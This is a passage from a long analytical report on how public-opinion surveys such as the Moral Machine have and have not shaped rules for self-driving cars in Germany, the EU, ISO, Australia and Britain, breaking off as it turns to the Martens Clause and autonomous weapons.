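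In a laboratory experiment reported in *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models*, Dalla Bona, Spoto and colleagues (2026) asked 185 people to imagine riding in a car that could sacrifice them to save three pedestrians. Some had seven seconds to answer, some had to wait at least a minute, and others had no set time. Across three dilemmas, 60 to 68 percent of the hurried group chose to sacrifice themselves, compared with 52 to 58 percent of those who had to wait. The difference is in the same direction as the one Frank and colleagues found, but it could easily be due to chance, and the sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

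Neither experiment included discussion. A person who thinks alone for a minute hears no objections and learns nothing about how the cars work. To find out how discussion affects people's answers, researchers would need to survey them before and after they heard the facts and argued with one another.

### A bad measurement or an unsettled opinion?

The Moral Machine may have measured public opinion inaccurately, but people may also have no settled opinion on some questions. Awad and colleagues raise both possibilities in their reply, writing that different methods may measure one stable set of preferences or bring out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified".

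The first explanation fits the results for gender and status well. When people could choose an impartial answer, clear majorities did so under every wording, and the Moral Machine's own users mostly set the sliders for gender and status to equality. Citing the original results as proof that the public wants cars to favour women or the wealthy misdescribes public opinion.

Whether most people want self-driving cars to take age into account depends on how researchers ask. Support for ignoring age ranged from 41 to 77 percent as the wording changed, and no wording is obviously neutral. Hardly anyone wants cars to favour the old, whichever way the question is worded. In Bigman and Gray's first study, only 0.5 percent chose this when they could choose to treat young and old equally.

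If the survey was at fault, a policymaker who wants to follow the public can commission a better one, with a representative sample, realistic risks and a third answer that spells out what the car would do. She can already rely on the finding about gender, at least in the United States and Britain, though even a stable opinion needs a further argument to justify a rule.

If opinion depends on the question, a larger or more representative survey won't help, because whoever words the question will largely decide the answer. A policymaker would have to explain why one version should count, for instance why citizens should judge as observers rather than passengers, and she can't settle that with another survey. She could rely only on preferences that stay the same when the question is reworded, or organise public discussion and see whether a firmer view emerges. If she only wants to predict a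 backlash, she should test the wordings people are likely to see in the news. For example, "Car programmed to kill pensioners" and "Car made no attempt to save child" could describe the same policy dispute, and both might anger the public.

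## Did Germany's ethics commission base its rules on public opinion?

Germany's ethics commission based its rules for automated driving mainly on German constitutional law. Writers often cite the rules alongside surveys, so readers might mistake them for a record of public opinion. The commission, which the federal transport minister had appointed, issued the 20 rules in June 2017, more than a year before the Moral Machine results appeared. The ninth rule forbids cars to choose between people by age, which conflicts with the answer that visitors to the Moral Machine usually gave.

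### How the commission worked

The commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), published by Germany's transport ministry (BMVI), describes how the members went about their task. Their brief was to "develop the necessary ethical guidelines" for automated and connected driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14 members. The others included philosophers, lawyers and engineers, an auxiliary bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the motoring club ADAC and the federation of consumer organisations.

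The commission divided its work among five groups. One, led by the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, dealt with unavoidable harm. The others covered data, the interface between people and machines, ethical questions beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. The full commission met five times in Berlin, and members also tried experimental cars. In January 2017 they heard nine outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke about dilemma situations, meaning unavoidable crashes in which the car's programming affects who is harmed.

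This account does not mention a survey, a public hearing or a call for comments. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers, understood the process the same way. In a 2021 passage that Paulo and colleagues quote, he accepts that there is nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but finds it "unfortunate that citizens were not given an opportunity to voice their preferences", especially where the specialists disagreed.

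The 2016 surveys in *Science* were available to the commission, but the Moral Machine results did not come out until 2018. The *Science* article is the third of 29 entries in the commission's bibliography, though none of the report's 19 footnotes cites it. That is not suspicious, since 16 of the 29 entries appear in no footnote. Somebody involved presumably knew of the surveys, but the report does not use them to support any rule, or even as context for a particular claim.

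The report also refers to public opinion in other ways. The members asked how much safer than a human driver a system must be before society accepts it, but they left that question, which calls for a prediction, unanswered. They also asserted, without citing evidence, that the guiding principle of humanism "now enjoys universal consensus". A survey could test that claim, but their argument builds on the dignity of the individual and would be much the same without the claim.

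### Rules 7, 8 and 9

Rule 7 requires a car to hit an animal or damage property if that is the only way to avoid injuring a person. The members had some doubts about making this a general rule, because damage to a road tanker could cause an oil spill, and damage to the power grid could black out a city. They adopted it anyway because engineers could build such a system and the members expected it to do the most good in most cases. They ranked animals above ordinary property because animals can suffer, but below people.

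In Rule 8, the commission held that choices between one human life and another depend too much on the particular situation for anyone to program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". Part of its reasoning comes from criminal law, which distinguishes unlawful acts from culpable ones. Paulo and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ancient case. Two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can carry only one, and the second pushes the first off to drown. Under German law his act is illegal but goes unpunished, because the law does not require him to sacrifice himself.

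A court reaches that verdict after the event, about a man who was fighting for his life. On the conservative reading that Paulo and colleagues describe, the excuse covers only someone whose own life is at stake, so it would not cover a programmer. The commission concluded that judges' verdicts on such cases cannot readily be turned into instructions written in advance.

The commission also worried about who would be deciding. On a hillside road, a driver who suddenly meets children can choose to drive off the cliff to avoid them. If software makes that choice, someone else has decided that the driver should die. The commission noted that this would remain an external decision even if the programmer acted "in conformity with the basic consensus". So a survey showing that nearly everyone agreed with the programmer would not have removed its objection.

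Rule 9 has four parts:

- Cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset one victim against another.
- A general program that aims at fewer injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The main ground is human dignity, which Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) explains in *Tod durch Algorithmus?* that this guarantee means nobody may reduce a person to an object or a mere means, and that all people have equal worth. If the law let algorithms decide over life and death, people could take this as approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others. In an interview with TUM, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a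 business ethicist who sat on the commission, drew the practical conclusion that no one may program a car on the principle "If in doubt, hit the man with the walking frame".

The commission also relied on the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 15 February 2006 on the Aviation Security Act. The court ruled that the state could not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because it would be treating the innocent people on board as mere instruments for saving others. The commission admitted that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute this position, and cited two works from the dispute, but held that lawmakers should observe it.

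This argument also has a bridging premise, that German lawmakers should follow the constitution as the court interprets it. This is much easier to defend than the premise that they should follow a poll, because the constitution already binds them, partly to protect people whom a majority might be willing to sacrifice. But the argument establishes only what German law may require. It doesn't settle whether the court was right, and someone who thinks the court was wrong about the airliner has less reason to accept the rules the commission based on the ruling.

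### Reducing injuries without offsetting victims

Two parts of rule 9 seem to contradict each other. A car programmed to reduce the number of injuries will sometimes hit one person to spare three, which looks very much like offsetting victims.

The commission answered that when engineers write the program, nobody knows who will be in a crash. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest at that point, including the people it will later harm. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for all.

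Suppose a car is about to hit either three people on one side or one person on the other, and each of the four is equally likely to be in any of the four places. If the car always hits the smaller group, each person has a 1 in 4 chance of being hit. If it picks a side at random, the chance is 1 in 2, so all four should prefer a car that always hits the smaller group.

The condition about equal risk is hard to meet, however. A motorcyclist who always rides alone will be the smaller group whenever the alternative is to hit a minibus. In those crashes the same program raises her risk from 1 in 2 to a certainty, so it is hard to argue that it serves her interests. The commission did not apply this test to age, but a program that favours the young would fail it, because it would lower the risk for some people by raising it for others, and an 80-year-old would know in advance that hers would rise.

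The members classed any killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong "without exception", even if it saves several people. They compared it to a death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly. That death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it took every precaution people could reasonably expect.

Lütge's interviewer at TUM, the Technical University of Munich, asked whether all this contradicted the judgment about the airliner. Lütge replied that the order to shoot down the plane concerns real people whom we can identify, whereas a program reduces casualties without anyone knowing or classifying the victims beforehand.

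The distinction is weaker than it sounds. The Aviation Security Act was a general law too, and parliament passed it before anyone knew who would be on a hijacked plane. Once a car's sensors have found one person on the left and three on the right, its software selects the one person to hit, whereas no doctor selects the patient whom a vaccine will injure. The commission's position leaves this tension unresolved, though it may still be the best compromise available under German law.

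The commission reported no full consensus on cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many will survive. An example is a car with failed brakes that is heading for five people and can turn only enough to miss either two or three of them. Turning would not endanger anyone who was safe. The commission thought it "would appear reasonable" to demand the course that kills the fewest people, but it recommended in-depth studies.

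### The rules beside the survey results

Awad and colleagues compared the German rules with their own data in *Nature*. The table converts their gaps into shares of matched choices.

| Question | German rule | Moral Machine visitors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or animals? | Rule 7 puts people first | Spared people in about 79 percent of choices | Agreement |
| Young or old? | Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age | Spared the younger side in about 75 percent | Conflict |
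| More people or fewer? | Rule 9 allows that reducing injuries "may be justifiable" | Spared the larger group in about 75 percent | Open, because the rule does not require it |

The agreement on animals is not evidence that public opinion influenced the rule, since the commission gave its own reasons for it. Public opinion and the rules do conflict on age, but less sharply than the table suggests, because support for ignoring age in later surveys depended heavily on how the question was worded. Large majorities wanted the equal treatment of genders that rule 9 requires.

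The 2016 *Science* surveys fit the rules no better. Participants tended to judge it moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger to save a larger group, but the commission refused to require passengers to give up their lives for others, and Lütge said that programmers cannot decide to sacrifice the driver. Participants also disliked a law requiring such sacrifices, so a drafter could have quoted the surveys for or against the commission's position.

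### Can opinion count against a rule?

Most of Awad and colleagues' use of the comparison is unobjectionable. They noted where the rules match public expectations, and warned that policymakers who keep the ban on using age will have to explain it and prepare for a backlash. They also thought policymakers should know that the public would strongly support programming cars to save more people, even if no regulation demands it. These descriptions and forecasts do not imply that the commission was mistaken.

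One sentence, which appears in both *Nature* and the accepted manuscript, is harder to interpret. Awad and colleagues wrote that the greater tolerance of jaywalkers in countries with weaker institutions "limits the generalizability" of the German guideline against sacrificing uninvolved people.

Awad and colleagues do not explain how they get from jaywalkers to that guideline. Perhaps they assumed that a jaywalker helps create the danger and so loses the protection the rule gives to uninvolved people, and that people in some countries would find this too harsh. But the commission did not say whether crossing on a red light makes a pedestrian an involved party.

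The differences between countries are also modest. In the supplement, Awad and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation rise in a country's rule-of-law score goes with a 3.4-percentage-point rise in sparing people who follow the rules. In the paper, they write that the three cultural clusters appear to share the preference for the lawful to the same extent.

A rule might fail to generalise because people elsewhere would not accept it, or because it would not be justified there. The supplement raises the first problem, arguing that even a universally right rule would work only if local people found it legitimate and palatable. Opinion can count against a rule in this sense, because a law does not protect people if everyone ignores it. But the evidence would have to show how people respond to rules, and visitors to the website chose only whom to spare.

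Public opinion counts for much less against the rule's justification. An argument from opinion would have to assume that a rule is right for a country only if most people there share the value behind it. That assumption suits some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. It is a strange assumption to make about a rule that protects individuals from being sacrificed to benefit others, because bystanders would need that rule more in a country where most people were happy to sacrifice them.

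A more obvious limit on using the German rules abroad is that they rest on German law, and neither the Basic Law nor a German court binds a parliament in Brazil or Japan. Supporters of rule 9 in other countries would need other grounds, possibly international human rights law.

Paulo and colleagues point out that in a democracy, any preference with majority support can in principle become law if it does not violate fundamental rights. On the commission's reading, those rights rule out ranking people by age but may allow programming that reduces the number of injuries. The members disagreed about such programming, so Bonnefon's regret about the missing citizens has most force there. Even so, they were stuck on whether saving more people is permissible, and a poll would mainly have shown that it is popular, which they could have guessed.

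### What commission members said about surveys

Armin Grunwald, a specialist in technology assessment who had served on the commission, was much blunter when the *Nature* paper came out. In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, a collection of expert comments in German, he said that we can learn nothing from games or surveys about whether a norm is ethically permissible. Otherwise, he argued, one could hold a poll after every serious crime, and most respondents would almost certainly favour introducing the death penalty. He accused the Moral Machine researchers of a beginner's mistake, the naturalistic fallacy, by which he meant deriving a norm from a fact about what people prefer.

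He also doubted that the dilemmas matter much. Driving schools do not prepare learners for them, and we give those learners licences anyway.

This is too harsh as a verdict on the whole paper. Awad and colleagues had written that policymakers need not go with public opinion, and predicting a backlash is not a fallacy. Grunwald has a better case against their hope that machines will "unerringly follow" a community's moral preferences. His comparison with the death penalty is a good argument against treating a poll as a mandate, but it does not show that widespread agreement never matters. He would ground ethics and law in sources such as a substantive conception of what a human being is, but people disagree about that too, so it needs its own defence.

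Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law who commented alongside him, was not on the commission. She welcomed the researchers' aim of starting a debate before the cars arrive, but argued for testing moral intuitions against ethical principles rather than the reverse, because intuitions can contain prejudice, for instance about the position of women. She also based the ban on ranking lives on international law. More than 160 states have ratified the UN human rights covenants, and in her view they could not lawfully write discriminatory preferences into law.

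Lütge had faced a version of the question in 2017, before there were any Moral Machine results. When he said that cars must not use age to choose whom to hit, the interviewer objected that most drivers would probably hit the older person. Lütge did not dispute this, but he did not think it settled what a manufacturer may program. He answered that a driver is a human being with a moral framework who makes a choice, whereas a programmer sets what a system will do in future situations.

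### From the commission's report to German law

The 20 rules were recommendations and bound nobody. In March 2021 the federal government sent parliament a bill on driverless vehicles, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which became law that year. It lets vehicles operate without a driver inside defined areas that the authorities have approved. A new section 1e of the Road Traffic Act lists what the vehicles must be able to do, and one requirement is a system for avoiding accidents that meets three conditions:

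- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must give no further weight to personal characteristics.

The federal motor transport authority will not grant an operating permit unless the manufacturer formally declares that the vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e. Rule 7 and the first part of rule 9 therefore became, in substance, conditions for putting a driverless vehicle on the road.

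The German government explained these conditions in notes attached to the bill. The conditions were meant to take account of the ethics commission's findings, and the notes cite the commission's recommendation 7 and repeat rule 9's examples of personal features. The government added that any law on dilemmas must respect human dignity and the right to life and physical integrity under Articles 1 and 2 of the Basic Law. It preferred a general rule because a list of specific crashes would always be incomplete. This part of the notes cites no opinion survey. The ban on weighing personal characteristics therefore has the same kind of support in the bill as in the commission's report.

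Section 1e omits the most disputed parts of rule 9. It does not mention the number of victims, forbid offsetting them, or say that reducing injuries can justify hitting the smaller group. Nor does it explicitly favour fewer casualties, though its duty to reduce harm might be read that way. The only related safeguard for uninvolved people is that a vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre from its remote human supervisor if it would endanger people, whether or not they are taking part in traffic. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues wrote that German regulation of moral dilemmas "remains ambiguous".

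Germany's transport ministry, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, set out the detailed procedures for approving and operating autonomous vehicles in an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). It has applied since July 2022, and an act of 12 May 2026 amended it.

In 2026, Germany still regulates driverless vehicles under the framework of 2021 and 2022. Some current proposals for reform are very practical. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, the digital industry's association, asks for simpler procedures for operators adding neighbouring streets to an approved area. It also wants companies, not only individuals, to be able to serve as a vehicle's technical supervisor.

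### Do later writers describe the rules correctly?

Some coverage has overstated the legal force of the commission's rules. Sophos' *Self-driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (2018), an article on a security company's news site, said that the 20 rules "will be obligatory for upcoming laws" on the production of autonomous cars. The commission had no power to bind parliament. Lawmakers acted three years later, adopting some of its recommendations on dilemmas and leaving out others. Futurium's *Researchers want to use this tool*, another article about the Moral Machine, correctly calls the rules "proposed" and notes that the survey results partly deviate from them.

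Citing the rules as evidence of what Germans think would be a different mistake, because the commission did not ask Germans for their views on age and self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues avoid this mistake, as does Futurium in its comparison. Both treat the rules as a standard that public opinion may or may not match.

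## What have other vehicle regulators, standards bodies and carmakers done with the surveys?

Jean-François Bonnefon, who co-wrote the Moral Machine study, regretted that Germany's commission had not heard from citizens. He later chaired a group of experts that advised the European Commission on the ethics of driverless cars. The group took its principles from European law and cited the study only when defining a dilemma.

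### The European Commission's experts

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) made 20 non-binding recommendations. The group that wrote it had 14 members from ethics, law, philosophy and vehicle research, and worked from June 2019 to June 2020. The recommendations are meant to guide behaviour rather than describe it, and they take principles such as dignity, justice and the duty not to cause harm from the EU Treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

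Recommendation 6 deals with dilemma situations. The group defined the term and added an endnote naming the 2016 *Science* surveys and the Moral Machine paper. Neither the definition nor the recommendation depends on the endnote, so the group cited this research as context.

The group did not say whom a car should hit. It treated a dilemma situation as the last moment of a longer process, in which the car manages risk through its speed, its position and the room it leaves for others. The car's behaviour is acceptable by default if three conditions hold:

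- The car followed the group's main ethical and legal principles throughout the events leading up to the crash.
- It distributed risk among road users in line with recommendation 5.
- It had no reasonable and practicable way of avoiding the situation earlier.

The group said it went no further because letting a car choose to hit a particular person may be both unethical and illegal, and because the car's predictions of what each option would lead to may be very uncertain.

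Recommendation 5 therefore matters most. It lets policymakers require extra care around road users who suffer more than their share of harm. Researchers would compare, say, cyclists' share of deaths with their share of the hours spent on the road. If cyclists fared much worse than others, cars could slow down near them or give them more room, as long as total harm to other road users did not rise above its current level. Recommendation 1 adds that no category of road user should be at greater risk from self-driving cars than from conventional ones.

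These principles can be applied to the example that Awad and colleagues used to defend the relevance of their survey. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, one self-driving program kills 15 and 5, and another kills 1 and 19. Both programs kill fewer passengers and fewer cyclists than conventional cars do, so both satisfy recommendation 1. But under the second program 19 of the 20 victims are cyclists, the kind of disparity recommendation 5 is meant to reduce. The group could therefore choose between the programs without asking what anyone prefers, although it did not say how large a disparity is too large.

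The group also suggested that cars might be more cautious around young children, because their movements are hard to predict. This resembles the popular preference for sparing the young, but the reason is different, and slowing down near a child does not mean choosing to hit an older person instead. Elsewhere the group listed elderly people, along with children and cyclists, among the most vulnerable road users.

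Bonnefon and colleagues gave the public a role through a principle of "inclusive deliberation". They wrote that their principles "cannot be applied with a mechanical top-down procedure", and that all groups in society should be heard when people interpret them. The public would therefore help interpret the principles but not choose them. They also proposed research and public discussion on whether extra protection for some road users would be acceptable. On dilemmas, they wanted officials and manufacturers to "reassure the general public" about recommendation 6 and also to discuss its implications with the public. These aims are in tension, because reassuring people assumes that the recommendation is right.

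The group's own consultation was narrower. It held one workshop on a draft, for researchers, policymakers, associations and industry experts. The group does not mention ordinary citizens in its description of the workshop.

### The beliefs and desires of humanity

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards written by committees of experts. One of them, ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), gives guidance on the ethics of vehicles that never need a human driver. In the introduction, the drafters predict that the public will not widely accept such vehicles until it feels assured of their safety. They add that the vehicles need driving policies that "align with the general ethical beliefs, needs, and desires of humanity", with some allowance for local differences.

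The drafters cite no survey for this, although read alone it sounds like an instruction to find out what people think and build cars to match. There is therefore no use of a survey to classify. They base their argument on a forecast about acceptance.

The instruction would also be hard to follow. The car that people believe is right may not be the one they want, as the social dilemma in the 2016 surveys illustrates, and then no car can align with both. What people need may differ from either, because they can be mistaken about their needs.

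The sentence has little practical force, given how the drafters describe the standard's scope. They say it does not provide "any guidance on the desired outcomes" of a vehicle's decisions. It offers points for designers to consider, and companies may choose to certify that they have considered them. The drafters recommend starting from United Nations values, such as human dignity, rather than from opinion data.

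The committee's 2022 draft was more ambitious. One objective was for vehicles to behave in all circumstances in a way "aligned with universal expectations of a fair society". This could mean what people happen to expect or what a fair society would be entitled to demand, and a survey could measure only the first. The committee dropped that sentence from the published standard. It also replaced "driving rules" with "driving action policies", which sounds less binding, but it kept the sentence about humanity's beliefs and desires. Quoting that sentence without the standard's scope gives a misleading idea of what ISO asks of manufacturers.

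### Safety in place of ethics in Australia

In 2018 Australia's National Transport Commission decided that companies did not need to meet a separate ethics criterion for automated driving systems. Under the scheme it recommended, a company must certify that it meets eleven safety criteria before it can supply such a system. The criteria include safe design, cybersecurity and what the car does when it can no longer drive safely. In *Government's Response to Ethical Dilemmas in Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues set out the reasons for not requiring an ethics criterion and criticise them.

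The Commission thought that these criteria already captured most ethical issues, and that an extra one might duplicate or contradict them. It conceded that the criteria might not help a car decide between human lives, but held that nobody can program such decisions. It also cited two Swedish researchers, Johansson and Nilsson, who argued that a car designed to drive within the limits of its abilities will rarely face a dilemma. Such a car would pass a row of parked vans slowly enough to stop if a child ran out.

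Rafiee and colleagues reply with a case in which a motorcyclist is following the car closely when a child appears between parked cars. Braking would kill the motorcyclist, and carrying on would kill the child. They add that engineers cannot foresee every hazard, and that a car which stops whenever it is unsure would be dangerous. The example is contrived, and most drivers would brake. But it shows that a regulator cannot remove moral choices from a car by leaving ethics out of the criteria, because the car's designers will still have determined what it does.

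None of the reasons Rafiee and colleagues attribute to the Commission refers to a survey. The Commission treated dilemmas as an engineering problem, so it neither followed nor overruled public opinion about them. Its critics want the public to join discussions of how cars should behave, and want that behavior to fit society's values, but they do not suggest settling the question by poll.

### A survey that supported a British recommendation

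British officials made more use of surveys, though mostly on questions other than whom to spare. In the UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, recommends that self-driving vehicles carry clear labels.

The Centre began with the principle that people have a right to know what kind of agent they are sharing the road with. It then considered objections that labels might shift responsibility onto other road users or encourage people to take advantage of cautious vehicles. It concluded that labelling was better on balance and added that "there is clear public support for the principle", citing a survey in which 86 percent agreed that it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself.

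The Centre used the survey as moral evidence, since respondents had said what must happen rather than what they would buy. It presented their view alongside a principle and some practical objections. Without the survey, the case for labels would be slightly weaker, but the main reason for them would remain.

The bridging premise is also easier to defend for labels than for crash dilemmas. A person who wants to know whether the car beside her has a driver is describing her own interest, which the label would serve, so her wish has some weight even if she has never studied road safety. Moral Machine visitors, by contrast, were judging what should happen to strangers.

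For *Driverless Futures?* (2022), Tennant, Stares and colleagues surveyed 4,860 members of the British public at the end of 2021. They noted that most surveys about self-driving vehicles treat respondents as possible customers, whereas they had addressed people "as citizens" and asked them how they wanted the future of transport to look.

The Centre did not treat the survey's results as binding, and recommended less disclosure than most respondents wanted. Sixty-eight percent wanted companies to publish full details of how their AI systems work, and only 12 percent thought companies should be able to keep the details private. The Centre recommended that companies publish an accessible summary of their safety case and show more to regulators and crash investigators. It explained that data sharing has to be balanced against protecting trade secrets.

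The Centre used another survey to forecast public expectations. It warned that if people came to see self-driving cars as they see trains or aircraft, they might expect the cars to be 100 times safer than those with human drivers. A footnote attributes this figure to a small survey. The recommendations don't depend on it, because the Centre declined to define an acceptable level of risk.

For unavoidable crashes, the Centre proposed that each company publish a "Safe and Ethical Operating Concept", a list of constraints on the vehicle's behaviour, ranked in case they conflict. In the Centre's example, avoiding a collision comes before avoiding passenger discomfort. The company would also have to explain how its vehicle handles emergencies, including what priority it gives to vulnerable road users, and the concept must not unfairly discriminate. The proposal does not draw on the Moral Machine.

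### Preferences as a design target

Nick Reed, who had served in Bonnefon's expert group, went further in his own work. In the foreword to Reed Mobility's *Self-driving but guided by humans* (2023), he hoped that talking to the public would reveal how the vehicles' operation "should be optimised to align with their preferences". This treats public preferences as a mandate if they alone set the target.

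The project behind that sentence was more modest. According to the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, which supported it, Reed's firm surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving bus service in a city. It then identified "ethical red lines" that seemed to have broad support, such as that the vehicles should improve road safety, obey a clear legal framework, and not take risks to save time or money.

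A regulator could not copy that last red line into law, because driving a bus at 30 miles an hour instead of 10 already means taking a risk to save time, and most passengers would be annoyed if it went at 10. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had asked companies to balance the need to make progress against safety. People can sincerely support a principle without wanting it applied literally, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

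Reed's fuller proposal leaves room for such decisions. In Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* (2023), he recommends "ethical goal functions", overall aims to guide a vehicle's software. Affected communities would help set these aims by deliberating together, and regulators would govern the framework. This is closer to moral evidence than the foreword suggests, though how close depends on whether regulators could reject what a community decided.

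### Britain's safety standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. The UK government published ten draft principles in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). It accepted comments until 9 September, according to its *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026).

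The Act sets a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes drivers who are intoxicated or distracted. Parliament therefore did not base its view of how cars should drive on how most people drive.

Ministers still had to decide whether to ask for more than the minimum. They had several kinds of evidence about public opinion, including an earlier consultation in which 56 percent of respondents favoured a "competent and careful" standard and 39 percent opposed it. Like visitors to the Moral Machine, those respondents had chosen to take part. Ministers used the figures as context, reporting them as part of the standard's history.

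A survey by DG Cities, a company that also does research for the government, pointed the other way. It found that setting the standard above careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support for self-driving vehicles. This is a forecast, and ministers decided against acting on it. They gave three main reasons:

- Nobody has defined or measured a standard higher than careful and competent driving.
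- A higher standard would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, which uses the same benchmark and which ministers expected to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.
- Extra requirements would delay the vehicles, and with them any improvement in safety.

The last reason resembles the warning about delay that Bonnefon and his co-authors gave in 2016, but they feared that buyers would stay away, while British ministers feared that approval would take longer. The survey suggests that the stricter standard might appeal to the public, so ministers were accepting some loss of support in exchange for faster approval. Whether that was wise depends on how long the delay would be, and the consultation gives no estimate.

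The government also commissioned six workshops in three places, which Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, including Reed, reported in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*. The workshops were deliberative, meaning that participants had time to learn about the subject and discuss it before they reached a view. Participants gave the "careful and competent" standard moderate support, and were more accepting of it once they understood that it was higher than average driving. They also found the phrase ambiguous. They could describe careful driving, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, more easily than the results it should produce.

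The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) says the findings "will inform" the principles, while *Start of new DfT research into public perceptions of automated vehicles*, by the contractor DG Cities, says public views would "shape emerging legislation". In practice, ministers combined the workshop findings with written responses from an earlier call for evidence, identified five themes, such as vehicle control and adapting to road conditions, and wrote one or more principles for each.

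Public opinion therefore contributed to the wording of a draft rule. Of the four uses, this is closest to moral evidence, but it fits only loosely because participants were partly explaining what they understood a legal phrase to mean. Parliament had already decided that the vehicles should drive carefully and competently. The workshops helped ministers spell out what that involves, which requires a much weaker bridging premise than using opinion to choose the standard.

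The draft does not rank people by age, gender or status. Under principle 6, vehicles should minimise the potential for harm and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. Under principle 7, they should be considerate around people who are more at risk, including both children and older adults. Minimising harm might often mean saving the greater number, which most Moral Machine visitors preferred, but ministers do not cite that preference as a reason.

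### What companies still have to decide

All of these bodies leave some choices to companies. Bonnefon's group asks manufacturers to adjust how their cars distribute risk, ISO and the Australian Commission rely on companies to certify themselves, and the 2022 British proposal would have each company write its own priorities. A carmaker could consult a survey when making any of these choices. Under the British proposal it would have to publish its priorities, so a company that wanted to favour the young would have to explain publicly why this was not unfair discrimination.

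The British consultation shows some of what companies use instead of surveys. One operator compares its software with an "ideal human driver", who never gets tired or distracted. Industry respondents opposed a stricter safety standard as unrealistic, impossible to measure and out of line with international rules. These arguments are about engineering and regulation and don't depend on public opinion.

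### The documents compared

None of these documents contains a binding rule based on survey preferences about whom to spare. That is weak evidence of restraint, because most of them are only advisory. The Automated Vehicles Act is binding, but it sets a level of safety and has no rule about who should survive a crash. The European, Australian and ISO documents also do not show how regulators in China or India have treated the surveys.

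| Document | Survey cited | Use | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| European expert group, 2020 | 2016 *Science* surveys and the Moral Machine | Context | None |
| ISO 39003, 2023 | None for the sentence on humanity's beliefs | None to classify | None, and the standard prescribes no outcomes |
| Australian Commission, 2018 | None in the reasons that Rafiee and colleagues report | None to classify | None |
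| British report, 2022, on labels | *Driverless Futures?* | Moral evidence | Added support to a recommendation that had other grounds |
| British report, 2022, on expected safety | A small survey | Forecast | None |
| Reed Mobility, 2023 | Its own survey and workshops | A mandate in the foreword, closer to moral evidence in the full proposal | Produced "red lines" that bind nobody |
| British draft principles, 2026, on the level of safety | DG Cities survey | Forecast | None, because ministers kept the lower standard |
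| British draft principles, 2026, on careful driving | Six public workshops | Moral evidence, loosely | Helped to shape the draft wording |

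## Have opinion polls been given moral authority in other areas of regulation?

None of the vehicle rules names public opinion as something lawmakers must follow. The laws of war come closer. Treaties on warfare have referred to the public conscience since 1899, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have used opinion polls to argue that it requires a ban. There was no such text to rely on in two other cases, European policy on care robots and a British rule on drugs for dying patients.

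### The Martens Clause

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons, but the law of war has a fallback for such gaps, called the Martens Clause. *Heed the Call*, a report Human Rights Watch published in August 2018 with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, traces the clause to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The great powers wanted a treaty setting out the rights and duties of occupying armies, and smaller countries feared that it would protect their people too little. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens broke the deadlock with a sentence promising some protection even in cases the treaty did not cover.

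The modern version dates from 1977. Where no treaty applies, civilians and combatants keep the protection of principles of international law derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about what humanity and conscience add to custom:

- On a narrow reading, the clause only reminds states that an act no treaty forbids may still be illegal under customary law.
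- Some lawyers treat humanity and public conscience as independent legal standards, so that a weapon is unlawful if it offends either.
- The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle view, on which courts and governments should use the two standards to interpret rules whose meaning is in doubt.

Human Rights Watch objects that the narrow reading makes two of the clause's three terms redundant. The United States took a narrow view in 2015, saying that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", but it considered the two standards relevant to moral discussion.

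If the narrow reading is correct, a poll has no legal effect, however large the majority. If the second is correct, a poll could help make a weapon illegal, and on Cassese's view it could decide a doubtful case.

### How Human Rights Watch used the polls

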